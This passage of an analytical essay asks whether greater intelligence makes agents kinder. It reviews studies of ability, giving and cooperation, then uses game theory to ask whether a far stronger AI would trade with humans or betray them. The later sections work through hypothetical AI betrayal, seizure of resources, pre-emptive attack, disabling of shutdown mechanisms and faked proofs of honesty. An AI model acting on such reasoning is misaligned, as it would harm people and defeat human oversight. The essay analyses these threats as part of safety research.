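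Studies of trust and of traditional values give this explanation some indirect support. Neuroscience News reports on research in which cognitive ability strongly predicted trust in high-income countries but much less well in lower-income ones. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that, within one population, the link was only about half as strong among people who had grown up disadvantaged. This is roughly what we should see if intelligence helps people learn whether trusting others benefits them where they live. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study of parents in which ability strongly predicted rejecting traditional norms among those who had attended college, and more schooling made the link stronger. Neither trust nor progressive opinion is the same as concern for others,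 but the effect of ability on both seems to depend on a person's surroundings.

Reputation seems a less promising explanation for the Swedish results. If it were the main cause, we might expect ability to have a stronger link with owning an eco-friendly car, which neighbours can see, than with making donations recorded in a tax register, which hardly anyone sees. Yet in the twin comparison, ability raised the chance of giving by 26 per cent and the chance of having such a car by only 13 per cent. Comparing cars with donations is a rough test, because a car costs far more than 200 kronor and people can tell their friends about their donations.

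A better understanding of consequences is a stronger candidate. The benefits of donating to medical research are distant and uncertain, and someone who can more easily follow how a donation leads to them may find them more convincing. That person would have a higher b but the same w. This could also explain part of the link with stated altruism, because asking people how willing they are to give to good causes partly measures whether they believe those causes do any good.

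The dictator game is useful because it removes most of these differences. Everyone can see what a pound will do for the recipient, so b is the same for all. If the gift is anonymous, r is close to zero. Differences in giving should then mostly reflect w. Abler people don't reliably give more in this game, but they do in Sweden, where b and r can vary a great deal. We would expect this contrast if ability mainly affects people's beliefs about giving, and the norms they have learned, rather than how much they care. The contrast isn't conclusive, because the laboratory studies were far smaller and used different tests of ability, so they could have missed a modest difference in w.

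### Reflection needs something to work on

Suppose part of the link does come from a change in ends. *The Expanding Circle* (1981), by the philosopher Peter Singer, describes how this could happen, and Pinker took the image of an escalator of reason from it. People begin by caring about their family and their group, but the reasons they give to defend their conduct also apply to outsiders. Elinder and Erixson cite Singer's suggestion that such ethical reasoning may be an evolutionary side effect of intelligence. Natural selection could have kept both intelligence and ethical reasoning as long as people gained more from being clever than they lost by being generous.

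A woman who cares about her daughter's pain may notice that a stranger's daughter feels pain in the same way. She looks for a difference that would justify ignoring the other girl and can't find one, so she starts to care about that girl too. A woman who reasons better might start to care sooner. In either case, reasoning would have changed what the woman wants for its own sake.

But her reasoning started from her concern for her daughter and added only the demand to treat like cases alike. Suppose an agent puts a weight k on the welfare of every person, itself included. The agent is impartial whether k is 1 or 0, so impartiality requires equal weights but doesn't determine how large they are. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips treats everyone's welfare alike, because it gives no weight to anyone's.

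Even in humans, consistency doesn't guarantee wider concern. Someone who finds no relevant difference between her own group and outsiders could care more about outsiders or less about her own group. If the British questionnaire results are accurate, more able people may be responding partly by caring less about their own group.

If this account is correct, a strong link between ability and kindness among humans would be compatible with the tendency version of the thesis, because intelligence would be building on concerns that nearly all humans start with rather than producing the good goals by itself. A machine with different starting goals could reflect just as carefully and end up with different values. The thesis is also compatible with people coming to value cooperation after practising it as a means, since what they come to value depends on what their surroundings reward.

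### Could reason find the starting point too?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that reason can do more than make our existing values consistent. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), they defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. They argue that evolution can explain why we favour ourselves, our children and our friends, which gives us reason to distrust those attitudes. Evolution can't easily explain a belief that distant strangers matter just as much, they argue, because acting on it would tend to reduce a creature's chances of passing on its genes.

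De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that careful thinkers in different traditions keep arriving at the principle because it is true and we can recognise it by reasoning. They compare this with advanced mathematics. Our ancestors didn't need it to survive, but they did need a general ability to reason, and that ability also lets us understand much that has no bearing on survival. On this view, a machine with the same ability could discover that suffering matters, whatever goals it started with.

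This argument is much better than the claim that clever people are nicer. But to get from the equal importance of everyone's good to any concern for others, one also has to know what is good. In a 2014 reply, the philosopher Guy Kahane points out that we would expect evolution to give us the belief that suffering is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits our favouritism towards our children, it seems to discredit that belief too. Defenders of the argument can answer that we know pain is bad from feeling it. If they are right, a machine that had never felt anything might lack the relevant evidence, however well it reasoned.

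De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument is also mainly about what can be known through reason. Like the earlier argument from moral facts, it therefore depends on the assumption that such knowledge would change the machine's goals.

The human evidence does little to settle whether ability changes what people value. In *Bright mind, moral mind?* (2019), Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues ran three studies of dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. They found no link between intelligence and preferring the choice with the best overall outcome. If reason leads towards Singer's kind of utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, we might have expected more intelligent people to favour that choice more often. The finding counts only slightly against this idea, because willingness to sacrifice one person is a poor measure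 of concern for everyone.

Finding that abler people change their moral opinions first wouldn't settle the question either. The Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden describes a project on the theory that arguments gradually move a whole population towards more liberal opinions, and that abler people move sooner because they understand the arguments more easily. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say people accept the arguments because they are sound, while someone who thinks everything depends on starting values could say people accept them because they appeal to concerns humans already share.

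To tell the two views apart, we need minds that reason well but start with different values. Among humans, the closest cases are people who have very little concern for others. Let A be a person's ability, and let E be how much concern she had for others to begin with, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose her anonymous giving follows

G = a + βA + γE + δAE,

where δ here is just a number to estimate. An extra unit of ability then raises her giving by β + δE. If reflection can only extend concern that is already there, ability should make no difference when E = 0, so β should be zero. If reason can discover by itself that other people matter, and this moves people to act, then β should be above zero. Abler people who started out callous should give more than less able people who started out equally callous.

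This study would be hard to run. Few people have no concern for others, and the able ones among them may be good at hiding it, so the gifts would have to be costly and private. Researchers would also need to measure E early in life, before reflection could change it much. But a β clearly above zero would be real evidence that intelligence improves goals, and none of the studies so far provides it.

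Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine could be very good at planning without being able to recognise moral truths. If β turned out to be zero, someone who believes in such truths could still reply that callous people lack a special capacity to recognise them, but they would be accepting that a person can be very good at planning without that capacity.

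## What able players do with less able partners

The Warwick researchers kept high and low scorers apart, so nobody played with partners of very different ability. A very capable machine would mostly deal with less able partners, and two later experiments from the same research group come closer to that situation. If ability brings more concern for others, we might expect abler players to make allowances for a weaker partner's mistakes. But if they cooperate because it benefits them, they should become more guarded when those mistakes reduce the benefit.

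### Mixed groups and separate ones

For *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 students at Heidelberg play the prisoner's dilemma with the Warwick payoffs and δ = 0.75. The students first took a Raven test of 36 patterns. Then 108 of them played in separate high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the other 106 played in mixed groups. IQs ran from about 76 to 106 among the low scorers and about 102 to 127 among the high scorers. As at Warwick, the researchers didn't tell anyone how they had formed the groups.

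| First 20 matches | Cooperation, compared with mixed groups | Points per round, compared with mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers on their own | 10 percentage points higher | 2.5 more |
| Low scorers on their own | 22 percentage points lower | 5.6 fewer |

Low scorers did better in mixed groups than in separate ones, and high scorers did worse. Low scorers gained more than high scorers lost, so the average player earned about 1.5 points a round more in mixed groups. After the 20th match, the high-scoring groups' lead over the mixed groups was too small to distinguish from zero, but the low-scoring groups were still 22 points behind.

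At Heidelberg, as at Warwick, test scores did not significantly predict students' first choice. Agreeable students had cooperated more at the start at Warwick, but at Heidelberg they were, if anything, slightly less likely to cooperate at the start. This weakens the earlier contrast, in which agreeableness mattered at first and ability mattered later.

High scorers also cut their cooperation more sharply after a betrayal in mixed groups than in groups of high scorers. One measure of this is the odds that a high scorer cooperates just after her partner betrays her, divided by the odds that she cooperates after mutual cooperation. In the first 20 matches, this ratio was about half as large in mixed groups as in groups of high scorers, and later it was less than a third as large. Low scorers reacted to betrayal in much the same way whether or not their groups were mixed.

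### How mistakes make players harsher

Proto and colleagues explain this without assuming that players' goals differ. They treat a strategy as a rule that a player has to keep track of. Someone playing tit for tat, for example, has to remember her partner's last move and prepare to copy it. She makes what the researchers call an error in transition if she loses track and prepares the wrong response. Pressing the wrong button when she knows the right response is an error in action. They expect transition errors to depend more on reasoning and memory, and action errors more on attention.

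They then rank strategies by harshness. Always defecting is the harshest, followed by grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. Tit for tat is milder because it returns to cooperation when the partner does, and always cooperating is the mildest.

If nobody makes mistakes, two players who both use tit for tat, or both use grim trigger, get 48 points every round. Now suppose that each loses track 10 per cent of the time. Cooperation keeps breaking down, so it earns less. Always defecting against such a player also becomes more profitable, because she sometimes forgets to punish. The defector gets 50 in the opening round, which makes up a quarter of an average match. In later rounds she gets 50 if her partner slips and 25 otherwise, so her average is

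0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 25) ≈ 33.1 points per round.

The same kind of calculation gives the other entries:

| Player's strategy, then partner's | Points per round, no errors | Points per round, 10% errors in transition |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat, tit for tat | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| Grim trigger, grim trigger | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| Always defect, tit for tat | 31.3 | 33.1 |
| Tit for tat, always defect | 21.8 | 20.8 |
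| Always defect, always defect | 25.0 | 25.0 |

With a 10 per cent error rate, a selfish player should choose tit for tat over constant defection only if she thinks the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above 32 per cent. Without errors, the threshold is 16 per cent. Some players who would cooperate in a careful group will therefore defect in a careless one. Their defections lower the expected payoff from cooperating, so still more players defect.

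Errors also change which cooperative strategy does best. When lapses are rare, tit for tat has an advantage over grim trigger because a pair can recover from a lapse. As lapses become common, this advantage shrinks because restored cooperation soon breaks down again. If players lost track half the time, a partner's next move would no longer depend on earlier moves, and only constant defection would survive.

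Proto and colleagues checked this with three accounts of how players adjust their strategies: copying those who earn more, choosing the best reply to what the group is doing, and learning from their own partners. Harsher strategies spread as errors increased in all three. But the model gives everyone in a group the same error rate, so it explains why a group that makes more mistakes becomes harsher, which is a slightly different question from how a careful player should treat a careless one.

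### Do the errors fit the data?

The researchers estimated errors by finding the strategy that best fitted each student's choices over five matches at a time, then counting the choices that didn't match it.

| | High scorers, separate | High scorers, mixed | Low scorers, mixed | Low scorers, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in action | 2.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Errors in transition | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
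| Blocks of matches that constant defection fits best | 6.0% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 29.0% |

Groups with more errors did contain more harsh play, as the model predicts, but the size of the effect is less certain. With transition errors at 2.7 per cent, a selfish player needs about a 20 per cent chance of having a cooperative partner, up only from 16 per cent. Errors in action raise that threshold further, and both kinds of error were more common early on, when the groups were settling into their habits. The two middle strategies, grim trigger and tit for tat, are also hard to tell apart. In at least 85 per cent of the blocks where either fitted best, the other fitted equally well.

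Low scorers made far fewer errors in action in mixed groups than among themselves, so a person's error rate isn't simply fixed. Proto and colleagues suggest that harsher partners made low scorers concentrate. They also found that low scorers revised their expectations faster in mixed groups, possibly because abler partners played more consistently and were easier to predict.

Across all the students, those with higher IQs revised their expectations faster (the correlation between IQ and slowness to revise was −0.35). But IQ was almost unrelated to how well students' opening choices matched their expectations. Abler students seem to have been better at learning what their partners would do, but no better at acting on what they believed. This favours the means reading, though the researchers assumed that students were trying to earn points for themselves.

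### Punishing a partner and exploiting one

In mixed groups, the high scorers mainly became less willing to cooperate with someone who had just betrayed them. This differs from exploiting the low scorers, which would mean betraying partners who would go on cooperating anyway. The high scorers were no more likely to break off mutual cooperation in mixed groups than among themselves. Constant defection was the best fit for 14 per cent of their play there in the first half of the session and only 2 per cent in the second.

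The study could have missed subtler exploitation. Suppose a player betrays her partner once every few rounds and then cooperates until the partner calms down. None of the four strategies the researchers considered describes her, so their method would probably count her as a cooperator who makes mistakes.

Harshness does not prove indifference either. A player who cared about her partners might punish a lapse so that they would learn, and the low scorers in mixed groups did learn. A selfish player has less reason to teach, because a match lasts only four rounds on average and much of the benefit would go to other people once the partner moves on.

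Proto and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) in which software sometimes changed a player's choice. Players became more forgiving as these errors increased. They may have wanted to deter carelessness and seen that punishing a partner for a computer's error can't make the partner more careful. Or they may have wanted to be fair and not blamed a partner for what a computer did. In either case, their willingness to forgive would depend on where they thought the mistake came from.

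### Telling players who is abler

Nobody at Heidelberg knew a partner's score, so the high scorers were reacting to what their partners did. In a separate experiment with 430 students, Lambrecht and colleagues tested whether merely knowing about a difference in ability changes behaviour. In some sessions, each student saw her own score on a line from 0 to 36 and a short range containing her partner's score. In the others, that part of the screen was blank. All the groups were mixed, and partners always differed by at least one correct answer. A student could be abler than her partner in one match and less able than her partner in the next.

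One hundred of the students played the prisoner's dilemma, again at δ = 0.75. When scores were visible, the more able player in a pair was about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the opening round, and the effect grew with the difference between the scores. There was only weak evidence that less able players also cooperated less in that round. Less able players more often cooperated while their partners defected, and they lost about 2.3 points per opening round.

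The abler players gained almost nothing from this, so distrust is a better explanation than successful exploitation. They may still have been trying to exploit their partners, since an opening defection looks the same whether a player fears betrayal or hopes to find an easy victim.

The result is also less secure than it sounds. It rests on only six sessions, three with visible scores and three without. Average earnings differed little, at 38.8 points a round with visible scores and 39.4 without, although the students who saw scores happened to have done better on the test by about two answers. When Lambrecht and colleagues estimated the abler players' strategies in the first half of the session, strategies that open with cooperation made up 87 per cent without disclosure and 86 per cent with it, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 12.5 points. The clearest change was in unconditional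 cooperation, which fell from 10 to 1 per cent.

### Who gives way?

The other 330 students played the battle of the sexes, where players who don't agree get nothing. One version used the Warwick payoffs of 48 and 25. In a more unequal version, the less favoured player got only 12.

| Effect of showing scores | 48 and 25 | 48 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Abler player presses for her preferred outcome | 6 percentage points more often | No clear change |
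| Less able player gets her preferred outcome | 6 percentage points less often | 5 percentage points more often |
| The pair agrees on an outcome | 5 percentage points less often | No clear change |
| Less able player's points per round | 2.2 fewer | 1.9 more |

In the 48–25 version, abler players tried to get their way but didn't succeed more often, because more pairs failed to agree. Their own earnings seem to have fallen by about 1.8 points a round. Lambrecht and colleagues also compared each student's choices across matches. When scores were visible, a student was about 9 percentage points more likely to press for her preferred outcome when she was the abler player. When scores were hidden, being abler made no difference. This is good evidence that knowing they were abler made students pushier, because a difference in character between more and less able students can't explain it.

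The abler players' restraint in the 48–12 version is harder to explain. If a partner gives way with probability q, pressing in a single round earns 48q on average in both versions, while giving way earns 25(1 − q) in the 48–25 version and 12(1 − q) in the 48–12 version. Pressing is therefore the better choice when q is above 34 per cent in the 48–25 version and above 20 per cent in the 48–12 version. Someone who expected a less able partner to give way would have had more reason to press in the 48–12 version.

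In a 2022 working paper, Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that abler players may have wanted a fairer division or may have expected their partners to refuse 12 points. The first explanation requires a specific dislike of unequal outcomes, beyond ordinary concern for a partner. If a player puts a weight w on her partner's points, her own preferred outcome is worth 48 + 12w and her partner's is worth 12 + 48w, so she prefers her own unless w is above 1. The second explanation has some support, because less able players' estimated use of forceful strategies in the first half of the session rose from 56 to 69 per cent when scores were visible, although their individual choices showed no statistically significant change.

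The two versions are also hard to compare because they were mostly played in different cities. Of the 170 students who played the 48–25 version, 138 were in Heidelberg, while 128 of the 160 who played the 48–12 version were in Frankfurt. The contrast seems to hold within each city. In Frankfurt, disclosure reduced agreement more in the 48–25 version, and in Heidelberg it raised agreement only in the 48–12 version. But each of these comparisons relies on a group of just 32 students.

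### Small gaps and equal threats

All these players were students who could understand a two-button game. In the prisoner's dilemma sessions with visible scores, the lowest score was 13 out of 36 and the highest was 32. An abler student might lose track less often or guess a partner's next move a little better, but she couldn't plan many moves beyond what he could follow or deceive him without any risk of his noticing. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a modest advantage, and extending that to a much larger one would take a separate argument.

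The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were also the same for both players. The less able player could punish a betrayal by pressing the other button, which takes no skill and hurts just as much whoever does it. An able player therefore had nearly the same selfish reason to cooperate with a less able partner as with an equal. Neither experiment paired her with someone who couldn't retaliate.

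## Whether cooperation would pay an agent far stronger than its partners

A very powerful machine might deal with partners whose retaliation could hardly hurt it. We can see what difference this makes by keeping the Warwick game at δ = 0.75 and changing only one player's payoffs.

### The same game with unequal players

Selfish players can sustain cooperation when the probability δ of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for betraying a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. With the Warwick payoffs (T = 50, R = 48, P = 25), this threshold was only 0.08.

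If one player is an agent that does nearly as well without its partner, its P rises from 25 to 47.5, and the δ it requires to cooperate rises to (50 − 48)/(50 − 47.5) = 0.8. At δ = 0.75 it therefore does better by betraying its partner. The partner's payoffs haven't changed, so he still loses 23 points in every round without cooperation and would be happy to continue, but either player can end the arrangement.

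Suppose instead that the agent needs its partner just as much but can seize the partner's resources, which raises T to 120. Cooperation then requires a δ of at least (120 − 48)/(120 − 25), or about 0.76, and fails again. If the agent can also live off what it seizes, P rises along with T and the threshold is close to 1.

| Stronger agent's position | T | P | δ required | Points from cooperating at δ = 0.75 | Points from betraying at δ = 0.75 |
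|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than its partner | 50 | 25 | 0.08 | 192 | 125 |
| Nearly self-sufficient | 50 | 47.5 | 0.80 | 192 | 192.5 |
| Able to seize resources | 120 | 25 | 0.76 | 192 | 195 |
| Both | 120 | 47.5 | 0.99 | 192 | 262.5 |

If P rises above 48, no δ is high enough, because the agent is better off alone even in the long run.

At δ = 0.75 a player can expect three more rounds after the current one, so the condition for cooperating is

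T − R ≤ 3(R − P).

The left side is what the agent gains by betraying its partner now, and the right side is what it loses later. The weaker player can affect the right side by withholding his cooperation, so that the agent loses R − P in each later round. He can affect the left side by destroying some of what the agent would seize, which lowers T. A partner who can neither withhold nor destroy anything the agent wants has no leverage. If the weaker player could destroy enough to cut T from 120 to 108, the required δ would fall to 0.72 and cooperating would again be the agent's better choice.

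The partner could also offer better terms. In the two middle rows of the table, betrayal earns the agent only slightly more than cooperation. An extra sixth of a point per round would keep the self-sufficient agent cooperating, and one extra point would do the same for the agent that can seize resources. The partner gains 23 points a round from cooperation, so he could easily give up either amount. But he has to give up more as the agent's alternatives improve, so even where cooperation survives, he may keep very little of what cooperation produces.

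A patient agent has more reason to cooperate. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the self-sufficient agent would cooperate without any bribe, and a machine that expects to last for centuries might well be patient. However, δ also depends on how long the agent expects to need its partner, so an agent that plans to replace its partner next year has a low δ however patient it is.

### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

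In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a character, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who openly thinks like the Foole can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, which he can't count on. He may get away with a betrayal, but only by luck, and that wouldn't make it reasonable.

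Hobbes's reply to the Foole is a good one to anyone who needs allies. Hobbes thinks everyone does, because people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. But later in the book, when he explains God's right to rule, he says that a man with irresistible power would have no reason not to rule as he saw fit. His reply to the Foole therefore depends on nobody having that kind of power.

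In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. By justice he means rules about property and promises, which he thinks people follow because the rules are useful to society. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of the Americas tempted them to imagine that they stood in this position, which is a warning that a stronger party may readily reach that conclusion.

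Hume's gentle treatment comes from compassion, so it depends on what the stronger side wants. We can represent this by w, the weight an agent puts on its partner's points. If the partner's payoffs are the ordinary Warwick ones and δ = 0.75, cooperating is worth 192 + 192w to the agent. For the nearly self-sufficient agent, betrayal is worth 192.5 + 87w, so it cooperates once w reaches about 0.005. For the agent that can seize resources, betrayal is worth 195 + 87w, so it cooperates once w reaches about 0.03.

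These weights are tiny because the two choices were already close, and an agent with more to gain would need more concern for others. Still, a very slight concern can decide what a strong agent does, and Hume assumed that humans would have some. If the tendency version of the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence would not by itself make it likely that a machine has any such concern.

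In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to show that self-interest alone gives people a reason to be moral. He argues that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps her agreements with people who seem likely to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Other people can partly see what she is like, so they offer her deals they wouldn't offer a cheat.

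Gauthier accepts that this reasoning applies only to people whose abilities are roughly equal or complement one another. Between unequals, one side may do best by coercing the other, and his theory gives it no reason to refrain. Animals and some severely disabled people therefore fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Many readers find this a strong reason to reject the theory as an account of morality, but it doesn't count against using the theory to predict what a purely self-interested agent would do.

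So all three accept that an agent could be too powerful for self-interest to restrain it. Whether a very capable machine would be that powerful is a separate question.

### Work worth paying for

Grace (2023) disputes the argument that a superior AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as clearing buildup from pipes or cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

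We can't get work from ants by force, because killing them would leave us with only dirt and a few crumbs. In Grace's view, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. If we could, even an offer as simple as "leave this house and we won't kill you" could benefit both sides. An AI could tell us what it wants and that it would give us something in return.

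However, that last deal shows how little the weaker side might get. The ants lose their home, and the most the humans would pay them to leave is what exterminating them would have cost. A stronger party can also do things other than kill or pay. People can communicate with dogs well enough to train them, but they bred wolves to be eager to please instead of bargaining with them. A machine that understood human minds might find it easier to alter its partners than to bargain with them.

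Grace also concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas there may eventually be nothing humans can do that AI can't. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that comparative advantage could sustain trade even after one agent becomes far stronger than its partners. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Although Alice is better at the job, doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

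A machine could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. Any chip time it spends steering a repair robot is time it can't spend finding primes. It may therefore prefer to have people maintain its servers in exchange for something it can produce with little chip time, such as a vaccine formula. Greater intelligence wouldn't end this arrangement, because it would make the AI's chip time even more valuable.

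The argument depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy is the scarce resource, an AI that can do the repairs with less energy than people will do them itself, and it may want the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips instead. That is possible, but one could just as easily guess that chips will become cheap to make and that land and energy will stay scarce.

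The example also assumes that Alice can only hire Betty or do the work herself, and can't take Betty's house. Comparative advantage explains why Alice would prefer trade to no trade, but not why a much stronger agent would prefer trade to seizure. Suppose a person's work saves an AI $10 a day after it has paid her, while the land and power she uses would be worth $15 a day to it. The trade is profitable, but the AI would gain another $5 a day by getting rid of her and using those resources itself. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

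Comparative advantage protects the weaker side only if its work is worth more to the stronger agent than all the resources the weaker side uses up, and the agent can't get that work done using fewer resources.

### What a fight would cost

Even an agent that would like to seize everything might decide that it would lose too much by fighting. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with two equally matched sides. If a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent. Both therefore have reason to accept any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 per cent.

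Changing the odds shows what happens as one side becomes stronger:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Share the war destroys | Share the stronger side expects from war | Most the weaker side can keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

There is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, as long as war destroys something. But when the stronger side is almost certain to win with few losses, the weaker side can keep very little in such a deal. If people were the weaker side, a small share of a very rich world might still be enough for them to live well, but they would have no way to demand more.

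A strong agent may also be unsure how strong it is. In the earlier example of an agent that can seize resources, betrayal was worth 195 points and cooperation 192, so a 2 per cent chance that betrayal would fail and leave it with nothing would be enough to deter it. But if successful betrayal were worth ten times as much as cooperation, the chance of failure would have to exceed 90 per cent. An agent that could wait might also postpone its attack until it was surer of winning.

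Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could ensure an AI would have a lot to lose by attacking them. One of their ideas is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over. This might harm the AI much more than people, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. Even an unreliable way of shutting the AI down could help, because it would make an attack risky. Both measures work only if the AI can't disable them beforehand and believes that people would use them.

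Uncertainty can also cause fights that neither side would choose with hindsight. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that although conflict always turns out to be wasteful, an agent's best strategy given what it knows can still lead to it.

For example, suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of resources. There is an 80 per cent chance that the weaker side is feeble and would win only 5 per cent of wars, and a 20 per cent chance that it is tougher than it looks and would win 40 per cent. A feeble opponent expects 4 per cent of all resources from war, and a tough one expects 32 per cent. If the stronger side offers 32 per cent, either opponent will accept, and it keeps 68. If it offers only 4 per cent, it keeps 96 when the opponent is feeble. When the opponent is tough, there is a war, from which it can expect 48. On average it gets

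0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 48 = 86.4 per cent.

An agent that cares only about its own share should therefore make the low offer, even though one time in five this leads to a war both sides would rather have avoided. A tough opponent could prevent the war by proving its strength, but that may require revealing how to defeat it.

Changes in strength are dangerous for a similar reason. If people expect an AI to overpower them in ten years, they have a reason to attack it now, and the AI has a reason to strike before they do. The losses from fighting therefore favour peace most when both sides know roughly how a fight would go and neither expects the balance of strength to shift much.

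### Contracts that make trade repeatable

Salib and Goldstein think the main difficulty is that neither side can trust the other not to attack. They model humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but an attack also ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate later.

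They argue that current law makes the problem worse. An AI system is its owner's property. The owner can delete it, retrain it or break any promise to it, so a system with goals of its own has little to lose by rebelling. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In one model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking, which gives both sides a selfish reason to keep trading.

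The model leaves out the chance that trade will end and any preference for earlier payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting for these would generally mean only that more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount factor, δ, is high enough. An endless stream of deals worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 the stream is worth 3,000, so attacking yields more no matter how long trade continues.

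This threshold is easier to meet if the two sides trade often. With one deal a day, a δ of 0.9994 means the relationship has about an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, which seems achievable. With one deal a year, the yearly chance of a breakdown would have to be below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein say their payoffs are only illustrative, so the exact threshold doesn't matter much. But their argument still requires future trade to be worth more than the resources an attacker could seize today, and a stronger AI could seize more.

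Each side also has to trust the other. If one side expects an attack, its best reply is to attack as well, even when peaceful trade would have made both richer. Using Salib and Goldstein's other payoffs, if all the future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other side will too. If the trade is worth 10,000, a 17 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems instead, would make the human side's intentions believable.

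Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a mix of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from people who could all hurt one another and had broadly similar needs.

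Another of their examples shows that a useful trading partner can still be a victim. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. This damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept the money while other people bore much of the loss. Trade protects a weaker group only if whoever decides to attack it would also bear the loss.

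Salib and Goldstein don't claim that giving an AI system rights would restrain one that could reliably overpower humanity. They write of such a system that "We are dead either way", whether or not it has rights. They expect rights to help with systems of moderate power, which are hard to control but would still risk a lot by fighting. Rights could also help such a system get rich and grow too strong to restrain, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to buy weapons and require human oversight whenever it improves its own abilities. Their proposal depends on courts and governments remaining stronger than the system.

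### Reputation among other powerful agents

If people can't punish a powerful agent, perhaps other powerful agents will. This is Hobbes's reply to the Foole on a larger scale. An agent that betrays its weaker partners may lose the trust of equals whose help it might need.

The loss could sometimes be small. In the two close examples, a penalty would deter the agent if it were as large as the reward that would have secured its cooperation. The self-sufficient agent would do better to keep cooperating with its weaker partner if its equals cut their trade with it by a sixth of a point per round. A loss of one point per round would restrain the agent that can seize resources.

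But the other agents would have to find out about the betrayal, take it as a sign that they might be next, and give up some profitable trade to punish it. The second step is doubtful. A farmer who slaughters his pigs doesn't frighten his bank, because the bank knows it isn't in the pigs' position. Powerful agents could likewise understand that a machine keeps its promises only to those who can enforce them. They may also want to exploit weaker partners themselves.

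Decision theory offers a more hopeful argument. An agent playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice. Its payoff is then 48 if it cooperates and 25 if it defects, so on some theories of rational choice it should cooperate, even though neither can punish the other. Some people hope that a superintelligence reasoning this way would treat humans well too.

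The reply is that such an agent cooperates only to get more of what it wants. It benefits from cooperating with a copy of itself because the copy's choice depends on its own. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does. So it matters how much people's choices depend on the agent's.

Suppose some people have locked up an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and they release it in return for a promise to leave them half the universe. Keeping the promise would halve the number of paperclips it can make. It has a reason to keep the promise only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. If they can't tell whether an AI will keep its promise and release it anyway, an AI that breaks the promise will make twice as many paperclips as one that keeps it.

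A machine far stronger than people has a reason to prove that it is honest, but a stronger reason to fake the proof, because it could then have everything. People would have to understand its mind well enough to tell a real proof from a fake one. If they understood minds that well, they could probably build a machine that was kind to them without any bargain.

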